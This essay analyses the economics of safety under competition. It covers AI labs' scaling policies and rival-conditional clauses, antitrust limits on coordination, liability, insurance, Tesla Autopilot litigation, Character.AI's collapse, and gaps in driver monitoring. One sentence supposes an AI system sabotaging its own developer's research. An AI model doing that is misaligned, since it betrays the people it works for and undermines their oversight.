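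Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem similar to the two-company game. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. In a remark to Time magazine that PC Gamer quoted, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company did not feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

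Competition was not the only reason. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. This uncertainty, which a monopolist would also have faced, made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, including security against the most capable states.

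Anthropic defends the change as the more honest option. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would betray the policy's purpose. It says the earlier versions worked in important ways, prompting its own staff to build better safeguards and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months. The new policy adds public safety goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding, and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but any company has that freedom, and the old policy had made pausing a duty.

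Some of the remaining promises depend on rivals and apply to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will at least match their protection, and delay if it must. Under a more general promise, if a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

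Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a clear lead. A company in that position loses little by waiting, because no rival is about to take its customers. Anthropic has also promised to match careful rivals, which addresses something like fear of missing out, where each company would wait if it were sure the others would too. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, or when Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

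Promises to match a rival can hold in principle if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. In the two-company game, suppose each company adds the safeguard until the other skips it, and then skips it for good. A company that cheats earns 11 once and 7 in every later round, instead of 8 every time. Cheating is unprofitable if the next round is worth at least three-quarters as much as the present one, which is true of rounds lasting up to about three years at a discount rate of 10 percent. A larger first-mover advantage makes cheating more tempting. If skipping alone earned 20, the rival would have to notice and respond within about ten months, and it can't respond at all if it can't see that the safeguard is missing.

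### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI had made its safeguards partly conditional on what its rivals did ten months before Anthropic's change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model needs strong safeguards before release if it reaches a "High" capability threshold, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. But OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes an exception under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception at the time.

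The clause's main defence is the four conditions OpenAI attached to it. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause therefore does not let OpenAI copy its most careless competitor. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and its leadership makes the final decision about safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

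There is a reasonable argument for such a clause where the danger is misuse. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same help, though it may still prevent some, particularly if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain. The argument is much weaker for dangers that begin inside a company. If OpenAI's own system sabotages its research, or a thief copies its weights, an equally careless rival adds a second dangerous system without reducing the harm from the first.

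These documents are imperfect evidence about competition, because they record what companies say they will do, and a company that wanted to save money would also have reason to blame its rivals. Still, the commitments Anthropic kept and dropped fit the two models fairly well. It promised to maintain or improve its classifiers, which are fairly cheap to run, whatever its rivals do, but it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, which could have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

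The simple two-company game fits less well, because it predicts that no company will add a safeguard alone, yet Anthropic did. Anthropic says that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. One explanation is that the advantage from skipping a cheap safeguard is much smaller than 3, so that a modest gain in reputation, or the conviction of the people in charge, outweighs it.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

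Two companies that would both earn more by adding the safeguard could agree to add it, but US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay products would invite suspicion even if the companies meant well.

The suspicion has some basis in the models. Choi and colleagues compare competitors with a pair of companies that choose their release dates together to maximise joint profit, which is roughly the definition of a cartel. In their model, such a pair sometimes behaves more safely than competitors would. In Tsoy's model, firms that acted together would spend less on safety because they would stop trying to win customers from each other. A judge who knew only that some AI companies had agreed to coordinate would not know whether to expect more safety or less.

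On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers may struggle to win, because publicly calling for everyone to slow down is not obviously the same as agreeing to do so. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage executives from discussing safety with their rivals.

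Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because companies can do a lot of safety work without coordinating. They can publish their methods, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and each can decide alone to copy what works. A joint delay is different because a company that fears missing out needs to know that its rivals will wait too, and the direct way to find out is to ask them.

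An antitrust exemption would let companies ask rivals to delay a release, but it would also let the largest developers lawfully discuss release dates, and outsiders would struggle to tell a pause for safety from one meant to protect profits. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, assure companies that they may warn each other about a new jailbreak, while leaving agreements on release dates as legally risky as before. Such guidance would help companies copy safeguards from each other, but it would not help them agree to delay a release.

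Anthropic and OpenAI have no formal agreement under their clauses, since each company decides alone how to respond to what it sees its rivals doing. But a published promise to be as careful as one's competitors looks a little like an offer, and a determined plaintiff might try to present it as one.

A law would be safer for the companies than an agreement among themselves, because obeying the same statute does not count as making a deal. US antitrust law also generally lets them lobby for such a law, as Amodei has since done. But a US statute would not bind a developer that operates only in China, and American companies would fear earning the payoff of 4 while that developer earned the 11. Choi and colleagues conclude that preventing a worldwide race may require the US and Chinese governments to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

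## Who pays for the harm, and what buyers can see

A court may hold a company liable for skipping a safeguard, even if no statute requires the safeguard and no rival has it. In the earlier example of a safeguard costing 10, waiting cost the company only 3.0 because it paid nothing for the harm to other people. If courts made it pay for that harm, waiting would cost it 12.95, and it would add the safeguard at once. Liability makes the company count harm to strangers among its own costs, which economists call internalising the externality, and no official has to work out which safeguard the company should buy.

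### Lawsuits or rules

Courts hold companies liable in two main ways. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. In theory, either rule leads companies to take the right amount of care. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that the proofs assume rational, fully informed companies and courts that work as intended.

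In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave two conditions under which those assumptions may fail badly enough to justify rules set in advance. The first is that the company could not pay for all the harm it might do. The second is that it might never be sued, because victims cannot tell who hurt them, the harm appears years later, or each victim loses too little to bother suing.

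Lawsuits have two other advantages over regulation. Companies often know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, and a regulator who guesses wrong will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Lawsuits also cost less to administer, because courts act only after harm is done, while inspectors must visit even the careful companies. Shavell concluded that most countries should use both methods.

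With AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours lawsuits, but victims may struggle to sue. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the companies that build on it and the people who use it. The review lists this uncertainty about liability among the market failures that weaken safety, along with competitive pressure and harm to third parties. One of its examples is a person whose likeness is used in sexual images without consent. The victim suffers the harm but may never have dealt with the company whose system made the images.

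### When the harm is bigger than the company

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about companies that are judgment-proof, meaning their assets are worth less than the harm a court could order them to pay for.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. (The figures are invented.)

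| Average per year | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $50 million | $5 million |
| Saving from the safeguard | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $30 million | $30 million |

The safeguard would benefit society by much more than it costs, but the company doesn't buy it because the most it can lose is the $10 billion it has. Higher damages wouldn't change that decision, because the company couldn't pay them.

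Under strict liability, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $60 billion, whereas $30 billion would be enough under a negligence rule. A company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, so the safeguard removes all of its expected liability instead of half. Shavell found the same advantage for negligence in his general model, though the advantage depends on judges knowing that the safeguard was reasonable.

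The leading AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion. But a software company's value is mostly expected profit, and a disaster could destroy much of that value before any victim collected damages.

A small effect works in the other direction. If a company would lose everything in a disaster, its victims can't collect the money it has already spent on safety, so they in effect pay part of that cost. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this can lead a company with few assets to spend more on safety than it otherwise would, even too much. In the example, this takes only about $15,000 off the $30 million cost, because a disaster is so unlikely.

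According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of judgment-proof behaviour. Judson Boomhower (2019), for example, studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to post bonds against the cost of cleaning up their wells. About 6 percent of producers, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, left the business immediately, and pollution fell.

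### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla can pay the damages for almost any car crash, so its cases test whether liability works when money isn't the obstacle. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, above the 45 that Autopilot allowed on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

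Neither victim in *Benavides* had bought a Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes it as the first case over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot in which the victim was a third party. In the first trial over such a crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

The plaintiffs said the car should have had a camera to check that McGee was watching, automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane, and geofencing, which would have stopped him from using Autopilot on that road. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

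Some of the most damaging facts were undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict him. Its manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road. Federal regulators later found that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak.

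In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, so its share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. Some of the testimony supports this. McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. But one of them, Mary Cummings, thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have locked him out of Autopilot that day.

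Trial judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July.

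Much of the appeal concerns what other carmakers were doing in 2019. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three features were not industry custom, and that jurors who now see them in many cars will judge an old design with hindsight. Hindsight is a real danger, and under Florida law, courts must judge a product by the knowledge available when it was built. But Cadillac was already selling a car with a driver-facing camera in 2019, so at least one of the features was feasible.

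American courts can hold a company liable for leaving out a safeguard even if the rest of its industry leaves it out too. Otherwise, companies that all left out the same safeguard would protect one another from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

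The Chamber's best argument is that liability could give carmakers a reason to leave out driver assistance. The plaintiffs argued that the three features were needed only in a car with Autopilot, so Tesla might have avoided the suit by selling a car with no driver assistance. That would be a loss if Autopilot, with the weak checks it had in 2019, prevented more crashes than it caused, but the verdict did not settle whether it did.

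A verdict that arrives so late deters less than its size suggests. If Tesla pays in 2027, eight years after the crash, each dollar will have cost it 47 cents in 2019 money at a discount rate of 10 percent, before any interest. Many victims also never sue or never win. In 1998 Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that punitive damages should make up for this, so that a company that pays in only one case out of four pays four times the harm when it does. Tesla's total is about 5.7 times its share of the compensation. By this reasoning, that would be right if victims won about 18 percent of similar cases, and the states' proposed limit would be right if they won 25 percent, but nobody knows the true figure.

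### Character.AI

Character.AI was a much smaller company, valued by investors at $1 billion in 2023. Users of its app talked to chatbots that played characters, and many were children. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Setzer's death followed a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters.

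His mother sued in Florida in October 2024. The same week, the company announced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls, which it introduced in March 2025. In May, a federal judge allowed most of the mother's case to proceed. More families sued in September, and at the end of October the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by 25 November.

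Each new protection came soon after a lawsuit, and the company could evidently build some of these protections quickly. But lawmakers were also putting pressure on the company. California had passed a law on companion chatbots earlier that October, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the same week the company announced its own ban.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms. When a company can't pay damages, one way for victims to collect them is to sue a richer partner, if they can show that the partner shares the blame.

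Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. The attorneys general of 42 states opposed a sale of its data, which they said included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In early December a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence and some other assets for $20 million. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer. A court must still approve both sales, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy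 auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash and that Character.AI still faces private lawsuits and investigations by states and foreign regulators.

The two sales would bring in about $52 million, less than a quarter of a single judgment the size of the one against Tesla. People with unsettled claims are paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The buyer in such a sale usually takes the business free of most old claims, so the product can stay on the market even if the money to compensate its victims runs out.

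### What buyers can't see

Buyers could discipline a company faster than courts do if they knew which products were safe. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof describes used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

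Suppose a hidden safeguard costs a company 6 and is worth 10 to the buyer, and half the products on sale have it. A buyer who can't tell which half will pay only 5 extra. Companies with the safeguard lose 1 on each sale and the others gain 5, so the careful companies drop it. Buyers eventually notice and pay nothing extra, although they would all have gladly paid 6 for the safeguard. A company that can choose its product's quality has even more reason to cut quality than Akerlof's car owners had. It would skip even a safeguard that cost 1, because buyers would pay the same either way.

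Companies can sometimes overcome this problem with guarantees, a good reputation or independent testing, such as the tests behind car safety ratings. These work less well for AI because companies keep much of the evidence private. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but often don't publish this information. Some of their reasons are legitimate, including security and trade secrets.

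Better information would help buyers protect themselves, but it would give them little reason to pay for protecting anyone else. A Tesla buyer who knew all of Autopilot's weaknesses might still have found a camera too annoying, since part of the risk fell on bystanders like Benavides Leon. Liability therefore matters most for bystanders. Shavell and Polinsky have argued that when the victims are customers, market pressure can partly or fully replace liability, but this applies only if customers can judge the risk, which the children who used Character.AI could not do.

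### Did safety fail to sell in 1956?

People in the car industry have long said that safety does not sell, and they usually cite Ford's advertising campaign for its 1956 models. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, promoted a safety package called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford, which soon toned down the campaign.

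The sales figures don't fit the joke well. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before, and 1955 had been a record year for the whole industry. In the 1956 model year, Ford's output fell by about 3 percent, from roughly 1.45 million cars to 1.41 million, while Chevrolet's fell by about 8 percent, from 1.70 million to 1.57 million.

The historian Joel Eastman disputed the industry's version in *Styling vs. Safety* (1984). Those who share his doubts point to Chevrolet's popular V8 engine and to pressure from General Motors executives, who disliked advertisements that reminded people of crashes. But the campaign was no great success either, since by one often repeated figure only 2 percent of Ford's buyers paid for the belts. A single model year can't show whether safety sells, because the competing cars also differed in engines and styling. Executives still had a convenient story to repeat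 for decades, and companies that believe it won't test whether safety sells again.

### Can insurers do the job?

An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster has reason to charge careful companies less, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

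The company in the earlier example would not buy full cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $100 million a year and its expected loss without insurance is only $10 million. If the law required full cover, adding the safeguard would cut the premium to $50 million. The company would save $50 million by spending $30 million, so it would buy the safeguard.

Insurance gives a company a reason to add a safeguard only if the insurer can see the safeguard and lowers the premium for it. If the insurer charges $100 million either way, the company saves nothing by adding the safeguard, whereas it would have saved $5 million without insurance.

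The required cover would also have to exceed $50 billion for the safeguard to save the company more than it costs. If the law required only $20 billion, the safeguard would save $10 million in premiums and $5 million in the company's own expected losses, which together are half its cost. American nuclear plants, which share the cost of a serious accident through a compulsory scheme, have about $16 billion of cover between them.

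Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund his research, explains when insurance is likely to help. He sees the most room for improvement in rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, since markets and ordinary lawsuits do least about those. Insurers can make that improvement only if the policies, the insurers and the market are of the right kind. Insurers have sometimes failed to monitor their clients, or underpriced risks to win business from each other.

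Trout therefore recommends requiring frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine accidents. The law should encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the developers. One insurer could fund safety research without rivals sharing the benefit, and would not have to cut prices to compete. The law should also bar pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses to insure only itself, because the risk would stay with the company. Trout thinks insurance works best when victims do not have to prove fault, which gives companies fewer ways to avoid paying. He doesn't expect any of this to happen without a mandate.

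Trout limits the plan to accidents, because criminals cannot insure their own deliberate attacks. There is also no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so the insurer would have to judge each developer's engineering, relying mainly on information from the developers that own it.

Insurers can also reduce their losses without making anything safer. In *Benavides*, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members hold nearly 63 percent of the US property and casualty market, joined the Chamber's brief asking the court to overturn the verdict. Trout mentions that insurers also sometimes lobby for stricter regulation of the companies they insure.

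## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

Drivers who steer for themselves have to watch the road, or they soon leave it. A partly automated car keeps its lane and its following distance for long stretches, so its driver can usually look away without immediate consequence. The driver must still notice the rare moment when the system fails.

Drivers are bad at supervising partial automation. Studies cited in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that drivers use phones and screens more when the automation is on, and look away from the road for longer. They do this even more in newer cars, which can steer for longer without interruption. One Tesla owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC News that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away" (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed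 asleep*). A carmaker that improves its automation may therefore need to improve its driver monitoring too.

It is also unclear whether the automation prevents enough crashes to make up for this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The cars with partial automation did not crash less often. The study covered only these two makers and model years up to 2019, so newer systems may do better, but the results give carmakers little support for defending weak monitoring on the grounds that the automation saves lives in other situations.

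### Hands and eyes

The cheapest way to monitor drivers is to measure how hard they twist the steering wheel. Cars with electric power steering already have a torque sensor that can measure this, so the check needs almost no new hardware. If the sensor registers nothing for a while, the car shows a warning. In the version of Ford's BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first warning comes after 15 seconds.

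Force on the steering wheel is an unreliable measure of whether a driver is paying attention. A driver watching the road may get a warning because his hands are resting too lightly on the wheel, and a driver reading a book may avoid one by hanging a weight on the rim. In 2016 a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, in the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

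The check can also be a nuisance. In a recent study of cars that require hands on the wheel, drivers got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 miles per hour.

A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column, and software uses its images to estimate the driver's head position and gaze direction. The software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell, and counts only glances at the windshield as attentive. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a warning on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver ignores it, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually slows to about 6 miles per hour or stops.

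Cameras can also miss inattentive or impaired drivers. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and the Mach-E's camera system is not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Popa lists sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owner propped in front of the lens as ways people try to fool cameras. A torque sensor and a camera together are harder to fool than either alone, but a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel can't use the torque sensor as a continuous check.

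### A recommendation to six carmakers

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo to find a better way than steering torque to tell whether drivers were paying attention. These were the six carmakers then selling partial automation that relied on torque alone. The NTSB also asked them to stop drivers from using the systems in conditions the systems were not designed for.

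Every company except Tesla had replied to the NTSB by 2020. In 2026 the NTSB still classed five of the responses on driver attention as acceptable and one as unacceptable. All six recommendations remained open, so after more than eight years even the five companies with acceptable responses had not done everything the NTSB wanted.

In May 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla executives had rejected engineers' proposal to use eye tracking, partly because of the cost. It also reported a concern that oversensitive sensors would annoy drivers. Musk denied that cost was a factor and called eye tracking ineffective.

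Tesla's Model 3 went on sale in 2017 with a cabin camera above the rear-view mirror. Musk said in 2019 that the camera was meant for when owners would hire out their cars as driverless taxis. Tesla didn't use it to monitor drivers until May 2021, almost four years after the car went on sale. The camera may not have been ideal for tracking eyes, particularly at night, and the software still had to be written, but Tesla had already paid for the part of a better driver check that is hardest to retrofit.

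The engineer who died at Mountain View in 2018 was driving a Model X, which had no camera to monitor the driver. There was no standard for driver monitoring, and in its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards with SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation. It asked NHTSA to then require monitoring that met those standards in every new car with partial automation.

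SAE never replied, and NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown no interest in taking part. NHTSA continued its own research and said in July 2025 that it had the expertise to write standards without SAE. It presented some initial results that November. When the NTSB's next report came out in March 2026, NHTSA had still not proposed a rule.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA can investigate a possible defect without a standard, and in 2021 it began investigating Teslas that had struck emergency vehicles or crashed near them. In June 2022 it widened the investigation (EA22002) to examine whether Autopilot's design undermined the driver's supervision.

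NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators studied 446 in detail, using data logs, crash recorders and video from the cars' cameras. For the other 510, which Tesla reported between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, though they also had video and logs for some.

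NHTSA set aside 489 crashes for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency's summary that closed the case, divides the remaining 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and an attentive driver could have avoided or softened the crash | 211 |
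| The car lost grip, usually on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver turned off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, apparently without realising it | 111 |

The 211 frontal collisions included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 of the 143 frontal collisions they studied in detail, investigators had enough data to work out how long the driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 500 feet in five seconds. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight of the 109.

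Investigators could check the driver's reaction in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, which is strong evidence that those requirements were inadequate.

The figures don't show how dangerous Autopilot was compared with ordinary driving. Drivers without Autopilot also hit things they should have seen, and NHTSA did not measure how long the hazard was visible in a comparable set of those crashes. It also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA argued that the same kind of avoidable crash kept happening and that the car's design made it more likely.

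For the second part of that case, NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Drivers could easily switch Autopilot on in many places, and it had strong control over the steering, but it did little to check that they were paying attention. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off. Other cars that NHTSA tested let the driver correct the course and then resumed steering by themselves. Drivers who lose the automation whenever they adjust the steering soon learn not to adjust it. NHTSA thought the name Autopilot made matters worse by suggesting that the driver was not in control.

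### The recall

NHTSA took these findings to Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot. It conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes in the remedy:

- larger warning text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y
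- closer monitoring of the driver just after he switches Autopilot on
- stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers whom the system has forced off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
- an optional setting that makes the whole system switch off when the driver overrides the steering, so that he notices

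Tesla made all five changes with software, which is probably one of the cheapest ways to retrofit a safeguard. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The suspension was the change most relevant to *Benavides*, because the driver in that case had kept using Autopilot despite repeated strikeouts.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the defect investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars. Nine were frontal collisions and the rest were in the other two groups. NHTSA's test centre had also covered the cabin camera in a Tesla and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

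NHTSA was also concerned that the setting was optional. Owners whose cars received the update had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" (Fortune, 2024).

Twenty crashes among two million cars in about four months is weak evidence by itself, because crashes could have become rarer and still reached 20. Checking whether they did requires the miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures by week, but does not appear to have published a conclusion in the two and a half years since.

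NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires an attentive driver. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026 it escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, about whether the system fails to warn drivers when visibility is poor. Neither investigation is mainly about whether the driver is awake. The congressman who wrote about the sleeping drivers in September asked whether NHTSA had tested the camera with its view blocked. NHTSA's engineers had done that test in 2024.

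### How other carmakers did

Tesla was an outlier, but the rest of the industry was not doing well either. In March 2024 the IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. Of the 14 systems it tested, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Among other things, testers checked how accurately each car tracked the driver's eyes and head, whether it detected a driver holding a phone-sized object, whether a weight on the steering wheel could fool it, and how it escalated its warnings. The institute said that software changes alone could fix some of the faults.

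The IIHS rated design features that it expected to matter, so a poor rating does not establish that a car crashes more often. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, began rating these systems in 2023, and some cars did noticeably better with one organisation than with the other. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of any agreement on what makes a system safe. The IIHS and Consumer Reports both rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, although the field as a whole was weak.

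### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford was not selling partial automation when the NTSB wrote to the six carmakers in 2017. Its BlueCruise system, launched later, included much of what the NTSB had asked them for. A camera monitored the driver, and the car allowed hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways. Two crashes in early 2024 showed that such a system can still fail.

On the night of 24 February, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was going about 75 miles per hour on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station, and the driver monitoring system recorded where he looked in the five seconds before the crash.

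| Where he looked, in order | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, never for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its timer allowed five seconds of looking away, but any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset it. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat, spending 96 percent of a journey looking elsewhere without a warning.

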